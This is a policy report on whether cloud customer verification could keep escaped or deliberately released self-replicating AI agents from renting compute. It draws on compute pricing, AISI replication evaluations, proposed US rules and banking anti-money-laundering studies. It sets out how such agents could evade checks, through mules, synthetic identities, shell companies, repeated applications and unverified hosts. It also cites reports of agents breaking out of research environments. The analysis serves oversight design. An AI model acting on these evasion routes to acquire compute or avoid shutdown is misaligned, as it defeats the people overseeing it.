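# Could customer verification at cloud providers stop autonomous agents from acquiring compute?

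## What would an autonomous agent need in order to rent computing power?

Customer verification means asking customers who they are and checking their answers against evidence. Banks call it know-your-customer (KYC) and do it because anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require them to verify customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious activity to the authorities. In recent years, policy researchers and some technology companies have proposed extending the practice to businesses that rent out compute, the processing power (mostly specialised chips) on which artificial intelligence runs. These providers range from the largest clouds to small hosts and marketplaces.

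*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) is an early and detailed proposal for verifying cloud customers. Egan and Heim were mainly worried about gaps in US export controls and the training of dangerous new models, but in a footnote they raised the possibility of an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks out more compute in order to copy itself. They argued that providers should make sure that whoever obtains compute is a legitimate legal entity. A scheme like theirs might not catch such a system, because they designed it around very large training jobs and left out the compute used to run finished models, which is the only kind that a copy of an agent needs.

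### Escaped agents and released agents

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Most agents do programming or office work for somebody who pays the bill. A self-replicating agent is an autonomous agent that sets up and pays for more running copies of itself. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses the broader term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the abilities an agent would need to acquire and manage resources, evade shutdown and cope with new obstacles.

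An autonomous agent could get loose in two ways. It could escape and run, without anyone's agreement, on machines its developer does not control, or a person could release it on purpose, for income, for sabotage or out of curiosity. An escaped agent has no legal identity or documents of its own, so it would have to apply under someone else's name or an invented one. A person who releases an agent can open the first account under their real name. Verification would not block that account, but it would give investigators a name. The two cases can also overlap, since a person may release an agent, lose control of it, and leave it running on accounts that a real customer opened.

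Deliberate release is probably an easier route than escape at present. To escape, an agent built on a company's private model would have to copy the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) out of guarded servers. Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals trained into these open-weight models, and developers cannot patch copies that others have already downloaded.

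### What a copy needs

Each running copy needs a model, money, an account, a means of payment, and enough time before somebody shuts it down.

An agent can run downloaded model weights on rented chips or buy access to a model that someone else runs. Identity checks at a compute provider don't affect the download. The essay *Personality self-replicators* concerns agents that buy access. They copy only their instructions and memory to a new machine and send requests to a commercial model over the internet. Each copy needs only a small ordinary server, without specialised chips. But it needs accounts with both the model's seller and the host, and either could check the customer's identity. The seller can also see the requests and cut them off.

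An agent could get money from the person who released it, from paid work, or from fraud and theft. A compute provider's checks give it little control over these sources. Banks, payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges have some control because they run their own checks.

Most proposals focus on the account. An agent with no legal identity could get one through a mule, a real person who lends their identity or account, knowingly or not. It could also use a synthetic identity, an invented person with a mix of real and false details, or a shell company, a registered company with no real business. Or it could look for unverified supply, meaning compute available without a meaningful identity check.

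A customer's payment method has often required an identity check already. When a customer pays by card, a bank has at some point verified the cardholder, and the provider benefits from that even if it makes no checks itself. With cryptocurrency, whether anyone has verified the customer depends on where they bought it.

A copy of the agent also needs to run long enough to cover its costs, or to set up a successor, before the provider closes the account. Ongoing monitoring of the account's behaviour affects how long the copy lasts, but an onboarding check doesn't, because it happens only once, when the account opens.

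All of this assumes that the agent rents computing power. Customer verification would not stop an agent that broke into a provider's systems instead. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned in a September 2026 post that rogue agents would try to take over one of the smaller chip clouds to run more copies. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reproduces the post.

### What a copy costs per day

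A small open-weight model can now run on gaming hardware. In *A 74B model at 128K, on one used 3090*, Bartlett (2026) ran a model with 74 billion parameters on a single RTX 3090, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA had built the model to fit in that much memory. It generated about 90 tokens (word fragments) per second, or nearly eight million a day if run continuously. A smaller model, with 26 billion parameters, reaches around 200 tokens per second on two of these cards, according to Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026). But the article also reports that in the first independent test on real coding work, the smaller model read the code and never edited a file. Cheap models may not yet be reliable enough to keep an agent solvent.

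The hardware needed to run a large model is harder to estimate. The estimate here assumes eight data-centre chips, a common number for one server. Eight NVIDIA H200 chips have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so it fits with little room left. A compressed model would need fewer chips, and a bigger one would need a second server.

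Three sets of prices from late 2026 give a range. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* is the price list of a mid-sized provider that bills by the second and asks for no commitment. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* collects offers from Runpod and from Vast.ai, a marketplace, and the figures below use its "typical" price. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) covers data-centre chips only, including the B200, a newer and faster NVIDIA chip than the H200. Multiplying each hourly price by 24, and by the number of chips, gives the daily cost:

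| Hardware | Runpod | overfeed.news | EconoTimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 3090 (small model) | $12 | $5 | – |
| Two RTX 3090s (small model, faster) | $24 | $9 | – |
| Eight H200s (large model) | $1,016 | $885 | $1,321 |
| Eight B200s (large model, faster) | $1,726 | $2,162 | $1,828 |

So a small copy costs roughly $5 to $25 a day and a large one roughly $900 to $2,200. The upper range can change quickly, as when the H200 price in the EconoTimes figures rose 14.7% in one week of November. Large servers are also scarce, so an agent with the money for one might still have to wait. Nanos and colleagues wrote in September that the supply of chips for rent had "gone to zero", although overfeed.news still counted 13 H200 offers in mid-November.

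The figures for large models also overstate the cost of running additional copies of an agent. The first copy costs $1,000 a day, but a server with eight chips can answer many requests at once, so several agents can share one set of weights and split the cost.

The cheapest paid access costs even less. Inferse's *Open-Weight Models in 2026*, a catalogue of 178 models, lists some at $0.10 to $0.14 per million input tokens. An agent that sends one request a minute, each with 50,000 tokens of instructions and history, would use 72 million input tokens a day. That would cost about $7 to $10, plus the charge for the model's answers and the rent on a small server.

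### What agents manage in tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks these abilities with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI needs to replicate itself. The tasks include passing the know-your-customer checks used in financial services and buying compute from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (December 2025) reports that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and that two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at copying themselves onto the new machine and keeping access to it.

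Agents scored highest on the steps where an identity check would act, which is a bad sign for customer verification. But the tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, and AISI judged that the models of the time were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without being noticed. If an agent had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would get through all four about 13% of the time. It could try again after a failure, unless the failure led to its detection. The models tested are now more than a year old, so their scores are better read as a lower bound on what current agents can do.

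### How a bank verifies a customer

A bank first collects a person's name, date of birth, address and usually an official identity number, or a company's registered name, registration number and place of business. It then checks these details against documents, or against databases such as credit files and government registers. For a document check, the applicant might submit a photo of their passport and a live image of their face.

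If the customer is a company, the bank also identifies its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. This can require tracing ownership through a chain of other companies. Many countries set the ownership threshold at 25%. The bank completes the onboarding check by screening all the names against sanctions lists and lists of public officials, who carry a higher risk of bribery.

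Once the account is open, the bank monitors it with software that compares its activity with the customer's stated purpose and flags mismatches, such as a student's account suddenly receiving large transfers from abroad. Staff investigate each flag, and if they cannot explain the activity, the bank sends the authorities a suspicious activity report, generally without telling the customer. The bank also keeps its records for years so that investigators can consult them later.

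Egan and Heim would apply much of this to compute. Under their proposal, providers would gather information about customers, look for fraud, keep records, and report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. In some ways a compute provider can monitor customers more easily than a bank can, because it already counts each customer's chip-hours for billing. But it sees little of where a customer's money came from, and an account running a language model around the clock on one graphics card looks much like that of an honest hobbyist or a small business. Chip-hours alone would reveal a very large training job, but probably not a small copy of an agent.

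### Refusing entry, raising the price, leaving a trail

People who argue about verification often have different aims in mind, and a check can fail at one while doing well at another.

The most ambitious aim is to prevent any agent from getting an account. This is hard because an agent can apply many times, and a single success may be enough, since one account can hold several copies of the agent. If each application independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* applications succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a check that stops 95% of false applications, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through is about 92%. Providers could lower that figure by sharing refusals with one another, since the attempts would then no longer be independent.

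A more modest aim is to make renting compute more expensive. If a usable identity costs *c* dollars and the provider closes the account after *d* days, verification adds *c*/*d* dollars to the daily cost of whatever runs on that account. With invented numbers, a $100 identity on an account that lasts ten days adds $10 a day. That nearly doubles the daily cost of a small copy at Runpod's $12, and adds about 1% to that of a large one at $1,016. If the provider closes the account after one day, the same identity adds $100 a day. The added cost therefore depends on monitoring as much as on the onboarding check, and is proportionally largest for the cheapest copies.

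Verification can also leave a trail for investigators. The difference between released and escaped agents matters most here. A person who releases an agent under their true name, or pays a mule who can identify them, risks arrest, which will deter some people. When an agent has escaped, there is nobody to arrest, and the trail may end with a mule who knew nothing or a victim of identity theft. The trail is still useful because a provider that finds one such account can search for others with the same document, card or owner, close them together and warn its competitors. Late detection is also more useful than in banking, where stolen money has often gone by the time a bank traces it. A compute provider supplies its product continuously and, as Egan and Heim point out, can suspend access at any stage, so a check that failed to keep an agent out can still help to shut it down days later.

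## What do cloud providers check today, and what does the law require?

Cloud providers check new customers mainly to avoid fraud and unpaid bills. When Egan and Heim wrote their proposal in 2023, no American law required providers to identify their customers, and Microsoft was still asking Congress for such a law in December 2026. Between those dates, the US government drafted a rule, attached conditions to chip exports and debated several bills. Most of these measures target foreign organisations that train large models. A self-replicating agent would more likely look like a small customer, quite possibly a domestic one, running a model that someone else had trained.

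### What providers ask of a new customer

The three largest clouds, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, generally ask an individual for an email address, a phone number and a payment card. They confirm the phone number with a code and test the card with a small charge or hold. They usually bill after the customer uses the service, so they lose money when a card is stolen or empty. That gives them a commercial reason to look for fraud, but a working card in a plausible name will often satisfy them.

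Cloud providers also limit what a new account can rent. This limit, called a quota, is often zero for servers with the most powerful chips. A customer who wants one has to request an increase and may have to explain what it is for. Quotas are meant to prevent runaway bills and ration scarce hardware, but they also act as a second check after sign-up. They would delay an agent that needed eight H200 chips, though an ordinary small server would normally fit within the starting quota.

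At specialist GPU clouds, the checks depend on the size of the order. A customer who wants hundreds of chips for several months negotiates a contract, and the provider usually wants company documents and evidence that the customer can pay. For a single chip by the hour, an email address and a prepaid balance are often enough. Because prepayment removes the risk of an unpaid bill, the provider has much less reason of its own to care who the customer is. Checks vary the most among small hosts. Some ask for a passport scan when their fraud software flags an application, while others serve anyone whose payment clears.

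Providers therefore check hardest where they have the most money at risk. A small copy of an agent, at $5 to $25 a day, puts relatively little at risk.

### Identity checks at AI laboratories

Agents that buy access to a commercial model also need an account with its seller, and sellers have become stricter about verifying identity. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations that wanted API access to some of its most advanced models to verify themselves with a government ID. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In 2026 the company added identity checks for people who wanted to use its models for security work that it otherwise restricts. That year Anthropic also began asking some Claude users for an identity document and a live photo.

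A limit on reusing identity documents would slow replication only once the seller had started closing accounts, because until then several copies of an agent can send their requests through one account. An agent that then needed many accounts would need many identities. These checks also apply to only some users and some models, and an agent running downloaded weights never encounters them.

### A threshold at the scale of GPT-4

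Egan and Heim wanted the government to know who was training the most powerful models, so their scheme would apply above a threshold of total computing operations. The threshold would start at roughly the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of models had reached that scale. The government would review the threshold regularly and could lower it as training became more efficient. Providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and begin verification before the customer reached the threshold.

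The duty would fall on providers with enough advanced chips to support such a training run, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and NVIDIA. Egan and Heim thought that these companies could handle the work and that it would affect few of their customers. They left open whether companies that train models on their own machines should keep similar records.

The scheme would check the customers it covered thoroughly. The provider would verify the company and all its beneficial owners against government registers, ask what the compute was for and, where relevant, investigate anyone to whom the customer was subletting it. It would then monitor for usage that didn't fit the stated purpose. The provider would report customers with a high-risk profile to the government. That profile could include names on sanctions or export-control lists, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding,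 and requests for far more compute than leading models need. A customer who could not explain its funding might lose access.

Some of these checks would work fairly well against self-replicating agents. An escaped agent would have trouble explaining where its money came from, and a growing number of copies would soon go beyond the purpose stated for the first account. But the checks would start far too late. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A server with eight H200 chips running at full speed performs about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 7 × 10²⁰ per day, so a single large copy would need almost 80 years to reach the threshold. A thousand such servers on one account would reach it in about a month, costing roughly $1 million a day at Runpod's prices. Even then, the scheme might not cover the account because it excludes running finished models, although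 Egan and Heim concede that providers cannot always tell running a model from training one.

They set the threshold so high because, they argued, a lower one would burden the industry and gather too much information to be useful. They accepted that some smaller models are dangerous too, but left those to other safeguards.

They also expected some customers to evade the threshold by splitting a large project into pieces, as bank customers split cash deposits to avoid reports, a practice called structuring. Providers would have to notice when one customer was posing as several, and could share information with competitors, although US competition law might restrict that. A population of agents with many small accounts across many providers would look much like structuring, even if no one had planned it. However, a few dozen copies of an agent would together use far less compute than a single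 large training run split across accounts.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) sets no minimum size for the rentals it covers. It applies to "infrastructure as a service", which means rented computing on which customers run software they choose. This includes free trials, whole machines and virtual private servers, which are slices of a shared machine. Renting a single gaming graphics card would count, and so would renting the small ordinary server that an agent needs when it buys its model's answers from another company. A company that sells only those answers would probably fall outside the rule, because its customers do not install their own software.

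Every American provider would have to write and follow a customer identification programme. The rule would require fewer details about a company than Egan and Heim suggested, but more about how the customer pays and connects:

| | Egan and Heim | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Those near or above GPT-4-scale compute | Foreign customers of any size |
| Company | Name, proof of incorporation, registered office, directors, board, tax number | Name, main place of business, country of incorporation |
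| Beneficial owners | Name, birth date and place, nationality, home address, official ID number | Name, address and contact details |
| Payment | Source of funds, if unclear | Card, account or cryptocurrency wallet number |
| Use | Stated purpose, subletting, broad usage patterns | Places of use; internet address and time of each access |
| Records | Above-threshold compute supplied or refused | Identity details and checks, for two years after closure or last use |

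The provider would verify a foreign customer before opening the account, using documents, other evidence or both. If it could not confirm the customer's identity, it could refuse the account or allow restricted or closely monitored use while it kept trying to do so. Each year it would tell the Department how many foreign accounts remained unverified, when it would close them and how it would stop the same people from opening new ones. That last requirement would help against an agent that kept reapplying.

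The rule's main weakness against autonomous agents is that it covers only foreign customers. Once a provider has established that a customer and all its beneficial owners are "U.S. persons", a category that includes anyone located in the United States, none of the other requirements apply to the account, so the provider need not keep the records or check later that the details are still accurate. An American who released an agent under their own name would be exempt, as would an escaped agent using an American's identity if the provider believed the claim.

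How much this exemption matters depends on what providers would have to do before granting it. The rule requires them to use "reasonable due diligence" to find out the true identity of anyone who claims to be American. A provider cannot separate foreign customers from domestic ones without learning something about everybody, so in practice the rule might have led to an onboarding check for all customers. A cautious provider could have asked every applicant for a passport. A less cautious one might have accepted an American card and billing address, which would have added little to existing checks.

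Under the rule's definitions, a customer must be a natural person or some kind of organisation. An agent is neither, so the legal customer is whoever's name is on the account. If that person is real, verified and willing, the provider has done everything the identification programme requires, even if an agent does all the work. The rule does not require a provider to ask whether a person is operating the account.

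#### Resellers and exemptions

Foreign resellers, which rent American compute and rent it out again, would need their own identification programmes. The American provider would have to hand over a reseller's programme within ten days of a request from the Department. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed its failings, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. These requirements would close an obvious gap, but a small copy of an agent could still run for those 30 days for $360, at $12 a day, which may be long enough to earn the money for another copy. The rule would not cover foreign companies that own their machines and keep them abroad.

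A provider could also avoid the identification programme by running an approved programme to deter abuse. It would have to look for warning signs, such as suspicious identity details, unusual behaviour or complaints from victims of identity theft, and respond by restricting payment methods, suspending accounts or calling the police. The Department would also consider whether the provider shared data with other providers and cooperated with investigators.

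This alternative might work better against agents than the identification programme, because it concerns how accounts behave and its text is not limited to foreign customers. But its purpose is to prevent "malicious cyber-enabled activities", which the rule defines as attempts to compromise computers, networks or the information on them. An agent that paid for its compute by writing software for honest clients would not fall under that definition, though it might still trigger an alert for anomalous activity, depending on how the provider designed its alerts.

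#### Large training runs

Providers would also have to identify and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Department would define the technical conditions separately. Its definitions include evading human control through deception among the dangerous abilities, so the drafters did consider something like an uncontrollable model. But they define training as a process in which a model learns from data. An agent that downloads finished weights and copies them to another server has not trained anything, so those reports would not reveal it.

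#### The rule's status

The Department based the rule on two executive orders, one that Donald Trump signed in January 2021 in response to foreign cyberattacks and one on AI that Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which undermined the training reports more than the identity checks. A public database of AI laws still listed the rule as a proposal two months later. Microsoft's renewed request for a mandate strongly suggests that no equivalent requirement was in force at the end of 2026.

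### Chip exports and remote access

A Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted chip may still be able to rent one in another country. Egan and Heim described a bill from July 2023 that would have banned such remote use by customers in China and Macau. They opposed the bill because, unlike with an exported chip, a provider can later cut off a remote customer's access.

Congress later returned to the idea with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department apply export controls to the remote use of restricted chips by foreign persons. The Department could then require licences, and providers would need to know who their foreign customers were to comply. But the bill would not create a general duty to identify customers, and it would have little effect on an American renting a gaming card. The larger question remained open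 in December, when The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reported that American lawmakers were increasingly concerned about Chinese access through US clouds.

The export rules already use customer verification in one setting. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider sales of chips such as the H200 to China case by case. One condition was that the recipient verify its own customers, to prevent unauthorised remote access. The condition applies to particular buyers of particular chips and is meant to keep out forbidden users such as foreign armed forces. A Chinese cloud company that followed it carefully might still accept an agent whose paperwork looked like that of an ordinary software business. The condition also would not affect the many chips already installed elsewhere.

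Because these controls apply to the hardware, the duty can reach small providers that no list of major clouds would include, which would help against agents. But it would have to cover domestic customers and much cheaper chips before it had much effect on small copies.

### Microsoft's call for a mandate

Microsoft has asked for bank-style customer checks since 2023. In May of that year, it proposed licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train and run them, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023). It said developers of such models should "know one's cloud, one's customers, and one's content". *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, by Microsoft's president Brad Smith, repeated the demand while discussing a Senate proposal to regulate AI. In this version, the developer of a model was responsible for knowing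 who used it.

Smith returned to the subject on 8 December 2026. According to The News International, he wanted the government to require cloud providers to screen customers who develop AI software on their infrastructure and to report questionable behaviour. The article presents this mainly as a way to limit Chinese access to American compute, but adds that Smith saw the checks as extra protection where open-weight models are concerned. Many self-replicating agents would depend on such models, and the company that rents out the chips may be the only business still able to refuse the agents service.

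Microsoft proposed customer checks as one of five measures, according to *微软总裁主张加强AI监管 建议赋予政府暂停危险模型发布的权力* (牛, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press. The others were legal limits on the most dangerous uses of AI, government evaluation of frontier models, a system for responding to accidents, and closer international cooperation. Microsoft wanted Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027. In arguing for it, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, cited agents that had broken out of research environments and tried to enter outside systems. He also said that some frontier laboratories privately doubted whether they could control the stronger models expected in the next six to twelve months.

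Smith was therefore worried about uncontrolled agents as well as foreign rivals. It is less clear whether his checks would apply to such agents, because the two reports describe the scope differently. In 牛's list, providers would verify customers who use high-risk AI capabilities or large-scale compute. In The News International's account, they would screen customers who develop AI software, which might include someone who rents one graphics card and adapts an open-weight model. 牛's version would miss that person unless "high-risk capabilities" included the ability to replicate and the provider could tell that the customer's model had it. Neither report gives a figure for large-scale compute.

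Both accounts also refer to major cloud providers, which already have the strongest commercial reasons to check their customers and the most staff to do it. A mandate that covered only these companies would tighten checks where they are already strictest and would not affect the marketplaces and small hosts.

Smith's proposal has no legal force, and Congress may not take it up. The customer checks are also only one part of a much larger request. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026), a same-day Reuters report on the speech, presents mandatory testing as the main demand. Smith wanted an agency with authority over AI models similar to the Food and Drug Administration's authority over medicines. Six leading AI companies had agreed to voluntary safety standards in September. A compromise in Congress could easily keep the testing and drop the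 customer checks, but testing alone would not stop an agent built on already public weights from acquiring compute.

### Rules outside the United States

The European Union has no general requirement for cloud providers to verify their customers. Its main cybersecurity law for essential services, the NIS2 Directive, requires cloud providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents. It also requires domain name registries and the companies that sell domain names to collect accurate registration details and have procedures to verify them. An agent that rented a server and registered a domain for it might therefore face a legally required check on the domain but not on the server. It could avoid that check by doing without a domain, which many kinds of work do not need.

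Britain has no general requirement either. Its anti-money-laundering rules cover banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and professions such as accountants and estate agents, but a company is not covered just because it rents out servers.

China and India go much further. India has required hosts to record and validate customers' names since 2022. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to obtain real identity information from users of many network services, and the large Chinese clouds ask for real-name registration before a customer can rent a server on the mainland. An individual typically registers with a national identity number and a company with its business licence. Unlike the American proposals, China's system applies to domestic customers and has no compute threshold, so even a person renting one small server has to register. An agent would need the identity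 of a real person or company to open an account, and the provider would know whose identity it had used.

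## Do identity checks keep criminals out of banks?

Nobody has measured how well customer verification keeps autonomous agents away from compute, but researchers have spent more than a decade measuring how well it works in finance. American banks have had anti-money-laundering (AML) duties since 1970, and after the September 2001 attacks Congress required them to run customer identification programmes and report suspicious activity. Nearly every other country has adopted similar laws under pressure from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to write international AML standards.

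The clearest evidence of what happens when a suspicious customer applies comes from researchers who posed as such customers. The text of the law shows little about this.

### Shopping for an anonymous company

Criminals value shell companies because a company can hold a bank account in its own name. International standards therefore require that authorities be able to identify a company's beneficial owner. In practice, identifying the owner depends on the firms that form and sell companies, since most official registries file the information they receive without checking it.

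For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for customers check those customers' identities. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking how much it would cost to set up a company and which identity documents the firm would need. They counted a reply as fully compliant if the firm wanted a certified copy of a photo ID, and as partly compliant if it wanted weaker proof of identity.

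Of the firms that replied, 22% asked for no identification, and 48% either asked for none or accepted the weaker kind. The 48% figure makes the firms look stricter than they were, because the other 52% includes firms that turned the business down. Figures in Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, imply that about 27% of replies were refusals and only about 25% asked for certified identification.

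The researchers also wanted to know what would change a firm's answer. Their baseline customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. Other versions of the email added a warning sign, a reminder of the rules or an offer of extra money. Chance decided which firm received which version, so differences in the answers should reflect the wording. These are shares of all emails sent, including those that got no reply:

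| Email | Offered a company without ID | Asked for certified ID | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms worldwide** | | | |
| Baseline | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Mentions FATF rules | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Mentions FATF rules and penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offers extra for confidentiality | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| Suggests corruption | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Suggests terrorist financing | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
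| **Firms in the United States** | | | |
| Baseline | 11.1% | 0.4% | 72.6% |
| Mentions the tax authority | 7.6% | 0.4% | 79.9% |

The corruption email came from a consultant on government procurement in a country with a reputation for bribery, who wanted as much confidentiality as possible. Firms offered anonymous companies to this customer about as often as to the baseline customer. Findley and colleagues also stress that fewer firms asked the corrupt-looking customer for certified ID, but much of that drop comes from firms being a little more likely to ignore this customer's email. Among firms that replied, about 34% asked the baseline customer for certified ID and about 33% asked the corrupt-looking one.

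The firms did react to apparent terrorist financing, mostly by not replying. But silence was not generally a sign of caution. When the researchers sent a harmless follow-up to firms outside the American sample that had never replied, 91% ignored that too.

Reminding firms of the FATF's rules made no detectable difference. Offering extra money made them less likely to ask for certified ID but did not make anonymous offers more common. Mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, cut anonymous offers by American firms from 11.1% to 7.6%. More of those firms stopped replying, but they did not start asking for certified ID. They seem to have worried more about a domestic agency that could take action against them than about the FATF.

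The results also varied greatly by country. On average, a customer would have had to approach about 8 firms in developed countries, 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens before one offered an anonymous company. In eight places, including Jersey, the Cayman Islands and Denmark, no firm offered one. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in *Anonymous shell companies*, a journal version of the experiment, and reported that firms in tax havens also responded to mentions of international law. Several of the countries with near-perfect records regulate these firms, so the checks can work much as intended when a government enforces them.

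But customers don't have to shop in a strict country. If each email has an 8.7% chance of success, as in the baseline, and the attempts are independent, 25 emails give about a 90% chance of at least one anonymous offer. Customers who can rent servers anywhere can shop around in a similar way.

The researchers measured whether firms asked for identification, but never submitted a document or bought a company. Their results therefore don't show how many firms would have noticed a forgery or a synthetic identity. Some firms that asked for little or no identification by email might also have asked for more before completing the sale.

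#### A decade of stricter rules

Governments tightened the law considerably over this period. Findley, Gullo and colleagues used a database of financial regulation in 61 jurisdictions, where even the lowest scorers in 2015 had stricter rules than most of the highest scorers in 1990. They then compared the first experiment with a repeat in 2020–21, which involved about 5,400 approaches.

The share of approaches that ended in an anonymous offer rose slightly, from 8.7% to 10%. The share that led to a demand for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, while refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The researchers warn against reading much into small changes, because they searched for firms differently the second time and the industry had changed. Still, these numbers offer little evidence that checks had improved.

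One possible reason is that many of the new laws created public registers of beneficial owners without requiring anyone to check the entries. The British register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. In the first experiment, firms in countries with stricter rules tended to behave better, but countries' scores for their rules explained only about 17% of the variation in firms' behaviour.

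### The same test on banks

Company-formation firms are a weak stand-in for banks, since many countries barely regulate them. So Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) ran a second experiment on banks themselves. For *Banking bad?*, they set up real shell companies and asked banks around the world to open accounts for them. Some of the companies came from places associated with corruption, terrorism or tax evasion, and others looked innocuous. According to the description of their replication data, they used a dozen companies to send more than 15,000 emails to 5,000 banks, and randomly varied the company's risk profile and claimed revenue.

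AML rules require banks to check risky customers more closely than safe ones, which is called a "risk-based approach". But risk had only a small effect on whether the banks offered an account or asked for proper identification, and the amount of money on offer had no effect.

The banks' indifference to money is the more surprising result. If they were knowingly overlooking risk for profit, they should have been more welcoming to richer customers. Findley and colleagues think staff may instead be following the same procedure out of habit, whoever writes to them. In 2019 David Lewis, then the FATF's executive secretary, similarly complained of a "tick-box process" and put the failure rate of banks' preventive measures at 100%.

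Checking every customer the same way out of habit might do less harm against agents than against money launderers. An agent posing as a small software company would probably not look risky, but a provider that always requires a passport would still ask it for one. Compute providers should therefore not expect much from rules that require closer checks on suspicious applicants, and the minimum they require of everyone is likely to matter more.

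The bank experiment stopped at the opening exchange of emails, so it did not test monitoring.

### What happens when governments enforce the rules

Researchers can also judge verification by looking at what happens to money after a government tightens its rules. They cannot run this as an experiment, so they compare places where the change should have mattered a great deal with places where it should not have, before and after the change.

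#### Colombia

In 2008 Colombia required its financial institutions to adopt a system for managing money-laundering risk. Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams (2026), in *Drug money and bank lending*, found that bank deposits then fell in municipalities with heavy drug trafficking, relative to other places. According to their working paper, they identified those municipalities by how much cocaine the authorities had confiscated there before the rule. Where exposure to trafficking was one standard deviation higher, deposits grew 1.2% less, a reduction equal to about an eighth of the earlier average growth.

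This is the best evidence here that anti-money-laundering rules can keep criminal money out of banks. But the drop became noticeable only about 18 months after the rule took effect, when the number of laundering cases reaching prosecutors jumped. Colombia's banking regulator had already urged banks to adopt know-your-customer processes in 1996. In 2005, the national unit that handles reports of suspicious activity received only 36 that could start an investigation.

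It is less clear where the money went. The published version of the study uses satellite images of night-time lighting, which pick up economic activity that official figures miss, and finds no sign of a shift from formal to informal business. Traffickers could still have hoarded cash or spent it abroad, which the images would not show. They did not go out of business. The working paper cites United Nations estimates that Colombia could produce 1,379 tonnes of cocaine in 2017, 31% more than in 2016. Banks that had relied on deposits from trafficking areas cut their lending elsewhere, which hurt honest borrowers.

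#### The United States

American regulators became much tougher on money laundering in late 2012. HSBC paid $1.9 billion to settle charges, and First Bank of Delaware lost its charter. *The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026) compares counties the government had designated as centres of drug trafficking with other counties, before and after the change.

Deposits in the trafficking counties rose relative to other counties, the opposite of what happened in Colombia. The main change was that branches and deposits in those counties shifted from small banks to large ones, while the total number of branches stayed about the same. Ağca and colleagues attribute this to compliance costs, which weigh more heavily on small banks. The study didn't measure illicit money directly, so some of it may have moved to the large banks too. That would be progress if those banks monitor their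 customers better, but not if they are merely harder to prosecute.

The researchers found no change in recorded crime. Businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as bars and restaurants, shrank in the trafficking counties, which suggests that criminals were not moving their money into them. House prices rose. The researchers thought better access to credit was a likelier cause than criminals buying property with cash they could no longer bank, because prices rose most in poorer neighbourhoods.

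#### Countries on a list

The FATF also puts pressure on countries by publishing lists of those with weak controls. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. After a country was added to the FATF's "grey list", the number of payments it received from abroad fell by up to 10%, while the number it sent did not change.

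The payment data do not distinguish dirty money from clean. The missing payments could be laundering that stopped, laundering that took another route, or wages and invoices that cautious banks stopped handling. Payments from other countries with weak controls were the most likely to fall, which fits either of the first two explanations. The effect also depends on what researchers count. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, looked at cross-border bank liabilities instead. Earlier work had found that listing did harm by this measure, but the effect disappeared when they used fuller data.

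The FATF also inspects countries at different times, which allows a wider comparison. *No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Lee, Fracassi and Roukny, found that these inspections led authorities to detect 37% more laundering cases. Trade between countries fell by 4%, mostly in the kinds of goods that launderers use to disguise payments, and it fell less when both partners had similar rules. The inspections seem to have disrupted one laundering method, but the paper found no measurable effect on fraud, drug trafficking or human trafficking.

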